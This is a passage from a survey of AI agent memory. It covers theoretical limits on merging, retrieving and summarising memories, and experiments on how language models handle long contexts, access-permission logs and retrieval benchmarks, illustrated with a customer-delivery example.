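*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) represents an agent's memory as K slots. When a question q arrives, software uses the question and the whole history h to pick one slot. The model answers deterministically from the question and that slot's contents alone, so for a given question each slot leads to exactly one action. The possible histories, questions and actions are finite in number, and each action a has an average reward μ_q(h, a) between 0 and 1 that does not change over time.

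The cost of a poor choice is the suboptimality gap,

Δ_q(h, a) = μ*_q(h) − μ_q(h, a),

where μ*_q(h) is the reward of the best action after history h. The best action has a gap of 0.

Under the paper's first theorem, the "exact forgetting boundary", a group of histories can share a slot, with no history losing more than a tolerance ε, exactly when some single action has a gap of at most ε for all of them. This is because, if such an action exists, the agent can take it for every history in the slot. Conversely, if a shared slot keeps every loss within ε, the action the agent takes from that slot has a gap of at most ε for every history.

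Whether two histories can share a slot depends on the answers they require, not on how similar they are. Suppose the question is whether to send a parcel to Mill Lane. A customer who has moved and a customer who has closed her account can share a slot, because the answer is no for both. Two customers whose messages differ by one digit in a house number may need separate slots.

This example uses a tolerance of 0.1 and two actions, a₁ (send the parcel to Mill Lane) and a₂ (send it to Harbour Street). In history h₁ the customer still lives at Mill Lane, in h₂ she is halfway through moving and can collect the parcel from either address, and in h₃ she has left Mill Lane. The gaps in the example are invented.

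| History | Gap for a₁ | Gap for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0.7 | 0 |

Action a₁ is within the tolerance for h₁ and h₂, so they can share a slot. So can h₂ and h₃, since a₂ is best for both. But h₁ and h₃ can't, because a₁ gives a loss of 0.7 after h₃ and a₂ gives a loss of 0.6 after h₁. The memory therefore needs two slots. Grouping h₂ with h₃ is better because it causes no loss. With only one slot, the agent does best by always choosing a₂, which has a worst-case loss of 0.6.

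The paper calls the smallest tolerance at which two histories can share a slot their decision distance:

d(h, h′) = min over a of max{Δ_q(h, a), Δ_q(h′, a)}.

Here it is 0.1 between h₁ and h₂, 0 between h₂ and h₃, and 0.6 between h₁ and h₃. In ordinary space, the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third point. No arrangement of the three histories as points, in an embedding or anywhere else, could therefore reproduce these numbers.

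A group of three or more may have no option in common even if every pair in it does. Suppose one customer accepts delivery to a neighbour or in the evening, another accepts the evening or a pickup point, and a third accepts the pickup point or a neighbour. Any two share an option, but no option suits all three.

### How many slots, and how hard they are to find

The decision covering number is the fewest slots that keep every loss within ε. It is 2 in the example. The decision packing number works from the other side and counts the largest set of histories in which every pair is further apart than some level. If more than K histories are all more than 2ε apart from one another, K slots can't keep the loss within ε. At least two of those histories must land in the same slot, and whatever action that slot leads to is bad for one of them. (The proof in fact gives a loss above 2ε, so the theorem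 is weaker than it needs to be.)

The packing number also gives a minimum memory size in bits, which is log₂ of the number of histories in the set. Eight mutually incompatible histories need at least three bits, however long each history is.

Finding the best grouping is NP-complete even when every reward is known exactly, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. The proof translates set cover, the classic problem of deciding whether K sets from a given list can together contain every element, into a memory problem. Each element becomes a history, and each set becomes an action that earns 1 for the histories in the set and 0 for the rest. The histories can then be grouped into K slots without loss exactly when K sets cover every element.

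A problem that is hard in the worst case isn't necessarily hard in ordinary cases. On small artificial problems with 20 contexts, the paper's fast approximate method had a loss about 9% above the best possible with three slots and about 1% above it with five. It matched the best possible loss with eight or ten.

In terms of Gu's four qualities, the forgetting boundary is a limit on precision. An over-general note is in effect a slot shared by situations that need different actions. For example, "leave her parcels with the neighbour" covers both the week a customer was away and the weeks she was at home. By the theorem, vagueness is harmless when the situations need the same action. A shop that sends every parcel by the same courier can forget which courier a customer used last time.

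The limit applies to what the model reads when it answers, so disk space doesn't count towards K. A shop can keep every message it has ever received and still face the limit, because only one slot reaches the model. The bounds above are for the worst case, which a rare history can determine. If merging ruins the outcome for a history that occurs one time in a hundred, the worst-case loss is 1 but the average loss may be 0.01.

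### Learning the slots from feedback

An agent doesn't know the rewards in advance. The paper's system, DeMem, starts with few slots and splits one only when feedback shows, with statistical confidence, that two contexts in it need different actions. The researchers measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses over T decisions compared with an agent that has the full history and knows every reward. For any method with K slots and A actions, some problems force an expected regret of at least

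c · T · ε*(K) + c · √(AKT),

where c is a constant and ε*(K) is the smallest worst-case loss that K slots allow. The √(AKT) term is the cost of learning by trial and error, and it shrinks to nothing per decision. The other term grows with every decision, and no amount of experience removes it.

DeMem's guaranteed upper limit on regret has the same learning term, apart from logarithmic factors, but it adds a term for trying every action repeatedly in each distinct context. The added term is acceptable when the same contexts keep recurring. But two customers rarely send identical histories, and if almost every context is new, the added term exceeds the largest possible regret and the limit guarantees nothing, so evidence that DeMem helps with real conversations has to come from experiments.

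The main experiment uses LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. For 1,000 pairs of questions, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the passages containing the evidence for each question. They then merged the evidence for both, cut it to fit the memory budget, and had a model answer both questions from what was left. Similarity barely predicted whether the answers were correct, with a rank correlation of 0.103 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For questions about time, the correlation was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

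This test is looser than the theorem requires, because the theorem compares histories for a single question and here the questions differ. Two pieces of evidence could also fail to merge just because they were too long together.

A comparison of search methods is more directly relevant to how agents work. Annotators had marked the gold evidence, meaning the messages needed to answer each question. With the same character limit, search by cosine similarity recovered 66% of the gold evidence, BM25 63% and DeMem 83%. A selector that knew the right messages in advance reached 89%. The gap between cosine search and DeMem was largest for questions about time, where they recovered 54% and 81%.

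DeMem received feedback that the search methods did not. While it built its memory, a language model acting as judge scored its answers, and a different judge graded the final test. DeMem can tolerate fairly noisy feedback. When the researchers reversed 20% of the first judge's verdicts at random, its overall LoCoMo score fell only from 91.1% to 88.9%. But a shop's agent rarely gets a verdict on every reply. The paper also attributes 85% of similarity search's failures to missing or buried evidence, but that figure comes from 127 questions that DeMem answered correctly, a sample that favours failures better selection can fix.

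The best support for the paper's approach comes from an experiment that replaced only the step that selects evidence in a standard RAG system and kept the stored text, the model and the prompt the same. The score rose from 63.7% to 72.5%. The same change raised a graph-based system's score from 73.7% to 79.9%.

The researchers also estimated how much of DeMem's error was unavoidable. On an annotated part of LoCoMo, even the best grouping would have lost 3.5 percentage points. Choosing the wrong slot accounted for 4.7 points and flaws in the slots' text for 2.4. Most of the error therefore came from DeMem's implementation, and better slot selection would have helped more than extra slots.

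### Memories that ignore the order of events

The forgetting boundary treats every decision as separate, but new messages keep arriving in an agent's store, and a later one can cancel an earlier one. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) prove a limit for memories that keep b original lines of a log and drop the rest. Their log records who may use which computer service, and they also tested language models on it, but the proof applies wherever the order of two events changes the answer.

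Suppose a customer starts a coffee subscription, then pauses and resumes it eight times, sending a message for each change, 17 in all. The last message resumes the subscription, so the shop should send coffee. If the last two messages were swapped, the subscription would end up paused, and the shop should send nothing. The wording of the messages gives no clue to their order.

Guo and Guo call a selection rule "order oblivious" if it picks the same messages however the log is shuffled, using random numbers to break ties. Suppose such a rule keeps four messages. Each of the eight pauses has the same chance of being selected, and so does each of the eight resumptions. Because the rule keeps only four messages, the chance that it keeps at least one of the two messages that changed places is at most 4/8. Otherwise, the model reads the same text in both versions and can only guess, with an error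 rate of one half. Overall, it is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

In general, with b lines kept and m events about the same thing (the "key"), where m is odd and at least 3, the error averaged over the two versions is at least

1/2 − b/(m − 1).

For b = 4, the bound is 1/2 − 4/16 = 0.25 when m = 17, and it rises to 0.40 for 41 events and 0.49 for 401. A smarter model cannot beat this bound, because the proof allows for a perfect reader. The bound also cannot be raised, because one rule meets it exactly. The rule keeps b pauses chosen at random and assumes the reader knows when all 17 messages arrived. With b = 8, it keeps every pause, and the reader can work out the last message from the gap.

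The theorem covers most of the scores that retrieval systems use:

- BM25 and similar word counts
- similarity between embeddings
- keywords that signal urgency
- a model's rating of each line's importance, if it reads the lines one at a time

Relevance and importance, two of the three parts of the score in Generative Agents, are of this kind. The third part, recency, is not, so the theorem does not apply to the full score. The theorem also excludes rules that score text containing dates or rising ticket numbers, because these reveal the order. If a model reads the whole log before scoring each line, the bound weakens by an amount that testers have to estimate.

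Sorting the chosen messages by date afterwards doesn't help, because the reader in the proof already has the dates but may not have the decisive message. This differs from the failure with the two addresses, where a search could return both messages and leave the model to choose. The theorem has little bearing on a customer who moves once, because there are so few events that a search returning four messages can include them all. The bound matters for things that change often, such as the status of an order or the current version of a file.

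The theorem does not apply to a rule that keeps the most recent messages, but such a rule has another problem when some people have more authority than others. Suppose only the account holder may change the subscription, and her flatmate sends four messages about it after her last one. A rule that keeps the last four messages about the subscription keeps none of hers. Guo and Guo show that the error is then exactly one half, because the retained text is the same whether she paused or resumed the subscription.

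### Keeping the last event that took effect

Guo and Guo prove that another rule makes no errors. For each thing the agent tracks, the rule keeps the last event that took effect, and the reader replays those events in order. The memory never needs more lines than there are things to track, however long the log becomes. The rule isn't order oblivious, because software must check each new message against the current record to decide which line to keep, including who sent the message and whether an earlier permission has expired. A structured store works the same way when it replaces an old address, except that this rule can keep the customer's original words.

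The proof assumes that the software reads every message correctly. Guo and Guo also simulated a reader that makes mistakes before a fixed rule updates the record. When it missed 10% of messages and reversed the meaning of 5%, the final error was 13.6% whether the chain had 3, 9 or 33 messages, because each new message wiped out the effect of earlier mistakes. Mistakes about authority accumulate, however. When the reader also gave 6% of messages the wrong rank, the error was 24% if 2 messages without the authority to change a decisive message followed it, 37% if 8 did, and 70% if 32 did.

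The current state takes up little space. Guo and Guo's log involves 24 pairings of a person with a resource, three ranks of authority, and 48 yes-or-no facts about groups and time windows. Each pairing has six possible states, so without expiry dates the whole state needs 24 log₂ 6 + 48, or about 110 bits. A token can carry about 17 bits, so seven tokens could in principle hold the state that a log of 256 events spreads over 7,000 tokens, but no model could be expected to read such a code. In the two plain-language formats that Guo and Guo tested, each tracked item took about 20 tokens. A shorter code needed about half as many, but the model decoded it less reliably.

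For the 24 pairings alone, 24 bits are enough to record who has access now. A memory that must also handle future messages needs 62 bits, because it has to record the authority behind each decision. The forgetting boundary therefore has a weakness when applied to a store that keeps changing. Suppose that in one history the account holder paused the subscription, and in another her flatmate paused it on an account with no other instructions. The right action today is the same in both, so the boundary allows them to share a slot. If the flatmate writes "resume" tomorrow, the right actions differ, but the shared slot no longer contains what the agent needs to tell the histories apart. A builder who merges memories therefore has to consider possible future messages as well as the agent's current decision.

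The result about order limits durability. Even if every line the search returns accurately records what somebody wrote, the agent can still be wrong about the present.

### Why one embedding cannot return every combination

Some questions need several stored items at once. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines which combinations of items an embedding search can return. In a simple case, each embedding is a single number, and three notes have the embeddings 1, 2 and 3. The search multiplies the query's number by each note's and returns the two notes with the highest results. A positive query returns notes 2 and 3, and a negative query returns notes 1 and 2, so no query can return notes 1 and 3 without note 2. Embeddings with more dimensions allow more combinations, and the paper proves a limit on how many.

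It assumes that every note and every query is an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions. For each possible set of k notes out of n, there must be a query that scores every note in the set above every note outside it by at least 2γ, a safety margin that protects the ranking from noise and rounding. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k notes from n. The proof shows that two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. A ball of radius γ around each query therefore overlaps no other, and all the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives the limit. At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard, each extra dimension multiplies it by 11.

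The theorem gives these minimum dimensions for γ = 0.1:

| Notes in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10,000,000 | 14 | 61 | 521 | 4,257 |

The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions. According to the theorem, that is too few to return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a collection of ten million, a limit that matters for web search. An agent that fetches ten notes from a store of 10,000 needs embeddings with at least 33 dimensions, and ordinary embeddings have far more.

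The popular summary, that a fixed dimension can't return every combination of documents, is true only if a margin is required. The paper's first version proved a bound with no margin, based on a quantity called sign rank. That proof was correct, but earlier work had already shown that for sets of k documents the sign rank is at most 2k, however many documents there are. If computers could store numbers with unlimited precision, four dimensions would be enough to return any pair from a billion documents. Real embeddings have limited precision, so Weller and colleagues replaced the bound with one that requires a margin.

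Real systems need many more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues tested a best case without language, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair from about 4 million documents.

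They then built a test in plain English called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short lists of things people like, and its 1,000 queries have the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. In a small version with only the 46 documents, the best model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two.

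The theorem doesn't explain these scores. Adjusting the vectors directly solved the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, but models with 4,096 dimensions still failed. Training on similar questions hardly helped. Something about how these models learn to turn language into vectors limits them long before the number of dimensions does, and Weller and colleagues leave open what that is.

Other kinds of search did better on the small version. BM25 found 97.8% of the correct documents in its top two results, and a model that stores several vectors for each document found 83.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, made no mistakes. But BM25 benefited from the words that the queries and documents shared. When the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding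 models.

Agents have ways around this limit on retrievability. The theorem covers a single search with one vector per note, and it requires that search to return every set of notes perfectly. An agent can run several searches, or fetch 20 notes and have a reranker choose among them. The theorem also doesn't identify which combinations will fail, so a builder can't use it to predict whether a search will return a particular pair of notes together, such as a nut allergy and a request for a gift box.

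### Summaries and the price of not knowing the question

Compaction replaces the original text with something shorter, and it has a limit of its own. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat it as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates the size of a compressed record to the errors it causes. They apply the same formula to an agent's notes, a shortened prompt and the internal data that a model caches while it reads. If the compressed memory holds B bits and the answer needs more than that from the history, the probability of error is at least

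(H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|𝒴|.

Here H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but has no memory, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. The proof combines two standard facts. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than its size allows, and an agent that is still uncertain about the answer must sometimes get it wrong.

Suppose the answer is an order code, one of 2²⁰ equally likely codes, and the summary holds 10 bits. The bound gives an error rate of at least (20 − 10 − 1)/20, or 45%. The actual error rate is much higher, because an agent with half the bits can guess the rest correctly only once in 1,024 tries. For yes-or-no questions, the formula never exceeds zero, so it sets no limit. The bound does explain why an agent can answer questions about the gist from a summary, since those answers carry few bits, but not questions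 about house numbers or order codes.

Colaco and Lahjouji point out that an agent usually writes a summary before it knows what anyone will ask, so it has to divide its limited space among all the possible questions. They estimate that this takes H(Q) extra bits, where H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question. That estimate can be much too low. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and the agent has one unrelated yes-or-no fact about each. If the agent knows which customer will write next, it needs to keep only one bit. If it doesn't, it needs all 1,000 bits to be sure of answering correctly, even though H(Q) is only about 10 bits.

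A store that keeps the original messages avoids most of this loss, since the agent can wait for the question before deciding what to read. Colaco and Lahjouji call this property reversibility and predict that without it, errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of times an agent summarises its memory. Their bound doesn't imply that rate. The same mathematics shows only that a summary of a summary can't recover what the first one lost.

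The size bound limits durability, one of Gu's qualities, in the sense of keeping information intact through updates. Reversibility also matters for verifiability. If the shop's summary gives the address as 9 Arbour Street and the original messages are gone, the agent has nothing left in memory to check the address against.

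## Experiments on how well models use what is in the context

Most of the limits just described apply when the model reads less than the full record. With full replay, a perfect reader would always find the customer's current address. In the experiments below, the model has the information it needs, so its errors mostly come from how it uses that information.

### Position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) drew attention to what became the best-known weakness of long contexts, which is that a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears. The study moved the document that answered a question to different places among documents that did not, and also asked models to look up one value in a long list of keys and values. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes the result as a curve, with accuracy highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest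 when it was in the middle.

The curve had a different shape in *HELMET* (2024), which found that, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with the most recent text and often did better with the middle than with the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short stretches of a long text greatly reduced the effect of position. Part of the weakness therefore seems to have come from training data, which developers can change.

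In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and found no notable difference in performance on a simple lookup when they placed the answer at 11 different positions in the prompt. Position did matter when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. Models put the different word in the right place most often when it came early. Moving an important fact to the top or bottom of the prompt may help, but these results don't support a general rule about which is better.

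### Length and distractors

In *Context Rot*, Hong and colleagues ran a "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one sentence in a long text and ask a model about it. They kept the sentence and question the same and lengthened the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence and question were less similar in meaning. A fairly dissimilar pair would be "We've just moved to 9 Harbour Street" and a question about a delivery address.

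Another experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger with longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

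In a more realistic test, the same researchers gave models 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, and letting models reason first did not close the gap. The researchers used labels marking the right passages to make the short versions, so the gap shows how much a perfect memory store could help. Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells a vector database. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out that Chroma benefits if models need help finding information.

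A longer text also contains more that might confuse a model, so Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They inserted padding between the facts and the question in short problems, and in a separate run asked the model to recite the problem. When essays padded the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

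Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48% at 30,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy on their tasks also fell when they put the facts right next to the question. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, leaving only a gap in the position numbers. The accuracy of Llama and a Mistral model still fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task at 30,000 tokens.

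Closed models mostly held up better. GPT-4o made no mistakes in the sums at any length and lost 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. (The published Claude figures are identical for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

One remedy for long contexts is to have the model recite the relevant facts, then answer the question in a new context that contains only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of padding in the original context, this raised Mistral's score on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the recitation is accurate.

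### Is it length or competition?

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this account for retrieval. The argument starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The evidence gets the share

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s* is its score and the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. With invented scores, suppose the evidence scores 5. A thousand unrelated tokens that score −5 leave it 96% of the attention, but one rival that also scores 5 leaves it half. Length is not free in this formula, though. A million unrelated tokens would leave the evidence only 2%.

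Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked five small models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or above when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, but fell to between 11% and 21% when sentences in the same format as the hidden one filled the same space. Across the five models, attention on the hidden sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer dropped, while length explained at most 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this does not prove that attention caused the errors.

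Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such sentences and between 25% and 52% with one or more. The text had no dates, unlike the shop's messages, or anything else to show which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Much of the loss therefore reflects unresolved contradictions rather than a weakness in reading.

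Liu's criticism of masking is stronger. On the same task, masking the neutral filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible didn't lower the score at all. Masking creates long gaps in the numbering of positions, which models don't encounter in training, so the loss can't be attributed to length. Blank space is also a poor control. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of it cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas ordinary neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

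Those objections do not apply to the essays Du and colleagues used, which were visible, ordinary text. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible if models can find a fact in a long text more reliably than they can reason from the text. Llama's near-perfect recitation fits that explanation.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also suggests that input length is not the main cause of the decline in performance. Models were given batches of items to process, and they performed worse as the batches grew. Padding each item from an average of 136 tokens to 326 made little difference.

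A small amount of unrelated text can cause most of the harm. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) placed unrelated chat before a question. GPT-4o's performance fell 12% with 4,000 tokens of chat and barely fell further as the chat grew to 64,000. If that pattern is common, a memory system that trims a context from 60,000 tokens to 10,000 may save money without recovering much accuracy.

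Newer models still lose accuracy in long documents, some much more than others. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026), almost all of the 26 models tested at both lengths did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. One very weak model scored higher, probably by chance. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points. At the longer length, models also invented answers more often about things the documents never mentioned. The study did not test models released since then, so the strongest of those may or may not have the same problem.

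### Reading a log of changes

An agent's history often contains several statements that were each true for a while, unlike a lookup test, where one sentence holds the answer. Guo and Guo's experiments use a log of access permissions to test whether models can work out what is true now. A typical question is whether a given service is currently allowed to write to a given database or other resource.

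The rules are in the prompt. A decision stands until someone of equal or higher rank changes it, and some permissions expire. A service can also get access through a group, and some resources accept writes only during an open "change window". Software computes the correct answer by applying the rules to each event in turn.

The histories come in pairs with the same background, wording and positions. The two histories in a pair differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one field of those events, and they have opposite correct answers.

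| What the pair tests | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Restored access | Grant, withdrawal, reconfirmation | Grant, reconfirmation, withdrawal |
| Expiry | Grant valid past the request | Grant that ended before it |
| Rank | Low-rank withdrawal, then high-rank grant | High-rank withdrawal, then low-rank grant |
| Decoy | Alarming withdrawal for another service | The same withdrawal for this service |

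The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases the model should approve and the accuracy on cases it should refuse, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.83 after 8 events and 0.48 after 256, though even the longer log fits easily in its context window. The score fell partly because the model became more inclined to refuse as the log grew, and partly because it lost the ability to tell the two versions apart. Restored access was particularly hard. After 64 events, the model wrongly refused 11 of 19 services whose access had been withdrawn and then reconfirmed.

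Guo and Guo then replaced the log with the current state, a list of the permissions, groups and windows in force. The list did not state the answer, so the model still had to combine entries to find it. After 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.85 with the list alone and 0.67 with both the list and the log, so unneeded text can still lower a model's score when the context includes a correct summary.

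### Unrelated events and repeated updates

Guo and Guo separately varied the updates to the permission in question, the events about other permissions, and the total length of the log to find out which of them harmed performance. They used AUC to measure how well the model ranked cases. AUC is the chance that the model leans further towards refusal in a case it should refuse than in one it should approve, so guessing gives 0.5.

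| Change to the log | Change in AUC, 14B model | Change in AUC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the same permission, from 3 to 17 | +0.007 | −0.015 |
| Events about other permissions, from 8 to 40 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Total length, from 64 to 256 events | −0.12 | −0.09 |

The effect of repeated updates was too small to distinguish from zero, although the loss could be as large as about 0.07. This seems to contradict Liu's finding that rival values do the most damage, but Liu's models had no way to choose between rivals, while the access log has an order and a rule. Guo and Guo note that their result also differs from earlier tests with overwritten values. They suggest this may be because those tests ask for the latest value, while theirs asks for a decision under several rules.

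Repeated updates increased errors in a short context. The 14B model made errors in 2% to 6% of cases when it saw only the latest two events about a permission, and in 18% to 31% when it saw the latest four, even though the extra events were accurate and the deciding event still came last. Guo and Guo conclude that this interference exists but that its effect is small compared with that of everything else in a long log. An agent that fetches a customer's last four addresses might therefore do worse than one that fetches two.

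### The operational horizon

Larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, kept track of the state for longer. In the next table, the current state comes from software that uses Qwen2.5-14B to interpret each log line and ordinary code to apply the rules. The token counts include the prompt and any text the model writes before answering.

| Reader | Events | Score from the log | Score from the state | Tokens per decision, log / state |
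|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 256 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 8,800 / 1,400 |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 9,600 / 1,500 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 7,300 / 900 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 27,600 / 900 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 7,700 / 1,200 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 28,100 / 1,300 |

QwQ-32B did well at 256 events but scored only 0.52 from the log at 1,024 events. Some of its attempts reached the limit of 16,384 generated tokens without a decision.

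Guo and Guo call the length at which a reader clearly needs the state its "operational horizon". A log has reached that length when the reader scores at least 0.10 higher from the state and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. The horizon is 256 events or fewer for both 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and Qwen2.5-72B. For gpt-oss-120b it is about 1,024 events, where the state's lead was 0.12, up from 0.04 at 256 events and 0.07 at 512. This estimate is uncertain, because when Guo and Guo repeated the 1,024-event run with a different random seed, the lead was 0.09, just short of the threshold.

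The horizon also depends on the task, so a builder can't measure it once for a model and apply it to every log. Guo and Guo tried a second set of rules, about when a shipment may leave a dock. With 256 events, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.98 from the log, as well as it did from the state. With 1,024 events, it scored 0.72 from the log and 1.00 from the state.

### Why a model loses entries from its own ledger

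Code produced the state in these tests. To test whether the model could keep the record itself, Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B maintain a ledger of up to 256 tokens and rewrite it after every 16 events. After 256 events, the same model scored 0.50 when it answered from the ledger.

The model could read the events accurately. When Guo and Guo showed it one line at a time and asked for fields such as the event type, service and resource, it got every field right in 35,743 of 35,744 lines. Lack of space does not explain the failure either. The final ledgers averaged 171 tokens, and only 8 of 80 mentioned the service and resource in the question.

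Parsing a line requires the model to report what that line changes, while maintaining a ledger also requires it to decide at every rewrite which old entries to keep, without knowing what questions will follow. The prompt told the model to drop facts that later events had replaced, but the model also dropped entries that it treated as inactive. Each new ledger draws only on the previous ledger and the next 16 events, so a lost entry doesn't come back unless a later event mentions it again. If an entry had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 16 rewrites would be about 19%.

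The ledger failed both because entries disappeared and because the model wrote wrong values in those that remained. In another version of the experiment, Guo and Guo gave the model correctly parsed updates and asked it to apply them to a table. The table still had the right service and resource in more than half of the cases, but the score was 0.59. The score rose to 0.70 when code kept the table and the model could change entries but not delete them. It rose to 0.80 when code also applied the rules, close to the 0.83 the model scored with a perfect record.

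### Do longer windows make memory stores unnecessary?

Larger context windows and better models could in principle let an agent read everything and do without a memory store. Anthropic calls waiting for larger windows an obvious tactic, but expects irrelevant material to remain a problem in windows of every size, at least where people want the strongest performance. It describes the loss in performance as gradual rather than sudden.

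The access-log results support the doubt about larger context windows. At 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b's log was 23,400 tokens, less than 3% of a million-token window. The model made mistakes even though the whole log was in its context, so a larger window would not have helped.

The evidence from better models is more favourable to full replay. At 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than guessing, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.95. No theorem prevents a model that sees the whole ordered log from answering perfectly, so the length of log that models can handle may keep growing. Guo and Guo did not test any of the leading closed models as readers, and they did not let readers use tools, which would allow an agent to search or sort the log before answering. For a customer who has sent the shop four messages, full replay is probably already the better choice, because it is simple and avoids errors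 in summarising or filing her messages.

Whether building the state saves tokens depends on how often the agent uses the history. Reading a log of 256 events takes the Qwen models about 7,000 tokens, and reading the state takes about 740. But building the state requires one model call per event, or about 117,000 tokens, so it saves tokens overall only after about 19 questions. Caching the instructions that every call shares reduces the tokens needed to build the state to about 12,000, and it then saves tokens after two questions. These figures count all tokens equally, although the tokens used to build the state go through a small model and are cheaper than tokens read by a large one.

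A model can also perform worse with a poor memory store than with none. Mem0, an open-source memory library, saves facts from each message and retrieves the ten most similar to the question. After 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.46 with it and phi-4, a similar-sized model from another family, scored 0.55. Mem0's search found lines about the right resource but did not prioritise the most recent ones. This weakness is similar to the one in Guo and Guo's theorem about order.

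Another system kept the entire log and, after receiving the question, selected every line that could affect the answer, about three on average. With those lines, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.78 and phi-4 scored 0.89, about as well as they did with the state built by code. An agent can therefore keep the whole log and show the model very little of it, provided that the software can identify the lines that could affect the answer.

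Someone has to supply that knowledge, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. Guo and Guo asked an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the rules in the written policy into code. On 2,000 new histories, its program gave 257 wrong answers, all because the instructions hadn't made clear that a reconfirmation restores withdrawn access. With that point corrected, the program made no errors.

Real customer messages would also be harder to parse, because a message may depend on an earlier one, while each line in these logs makes sense alone.

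## Tests of retrieval and recall

In most of the reading experiments, the model already had the fact it needed in its context. An agent with a large store has to find the fact first. Some researchers test this by keeping the agent and the questions the same and changing the search tool. Others run a complete memory system over a long history and then ask it questions about that history.

### Keyword search against embeddings

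*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. A question might describe a person by five characteristics, and the agent has to find documents that confirm all five. On average, 6 documents contain the evidence for a question, and 76 others look relevant without answering it. Earlier tests with these questions used live web search, whose results change over time and whose ranking method is secret.

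The agents searched with a tool that returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. Replacing BM25, the keyword method, with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised every agent's accuracy, and most agents also searched less.

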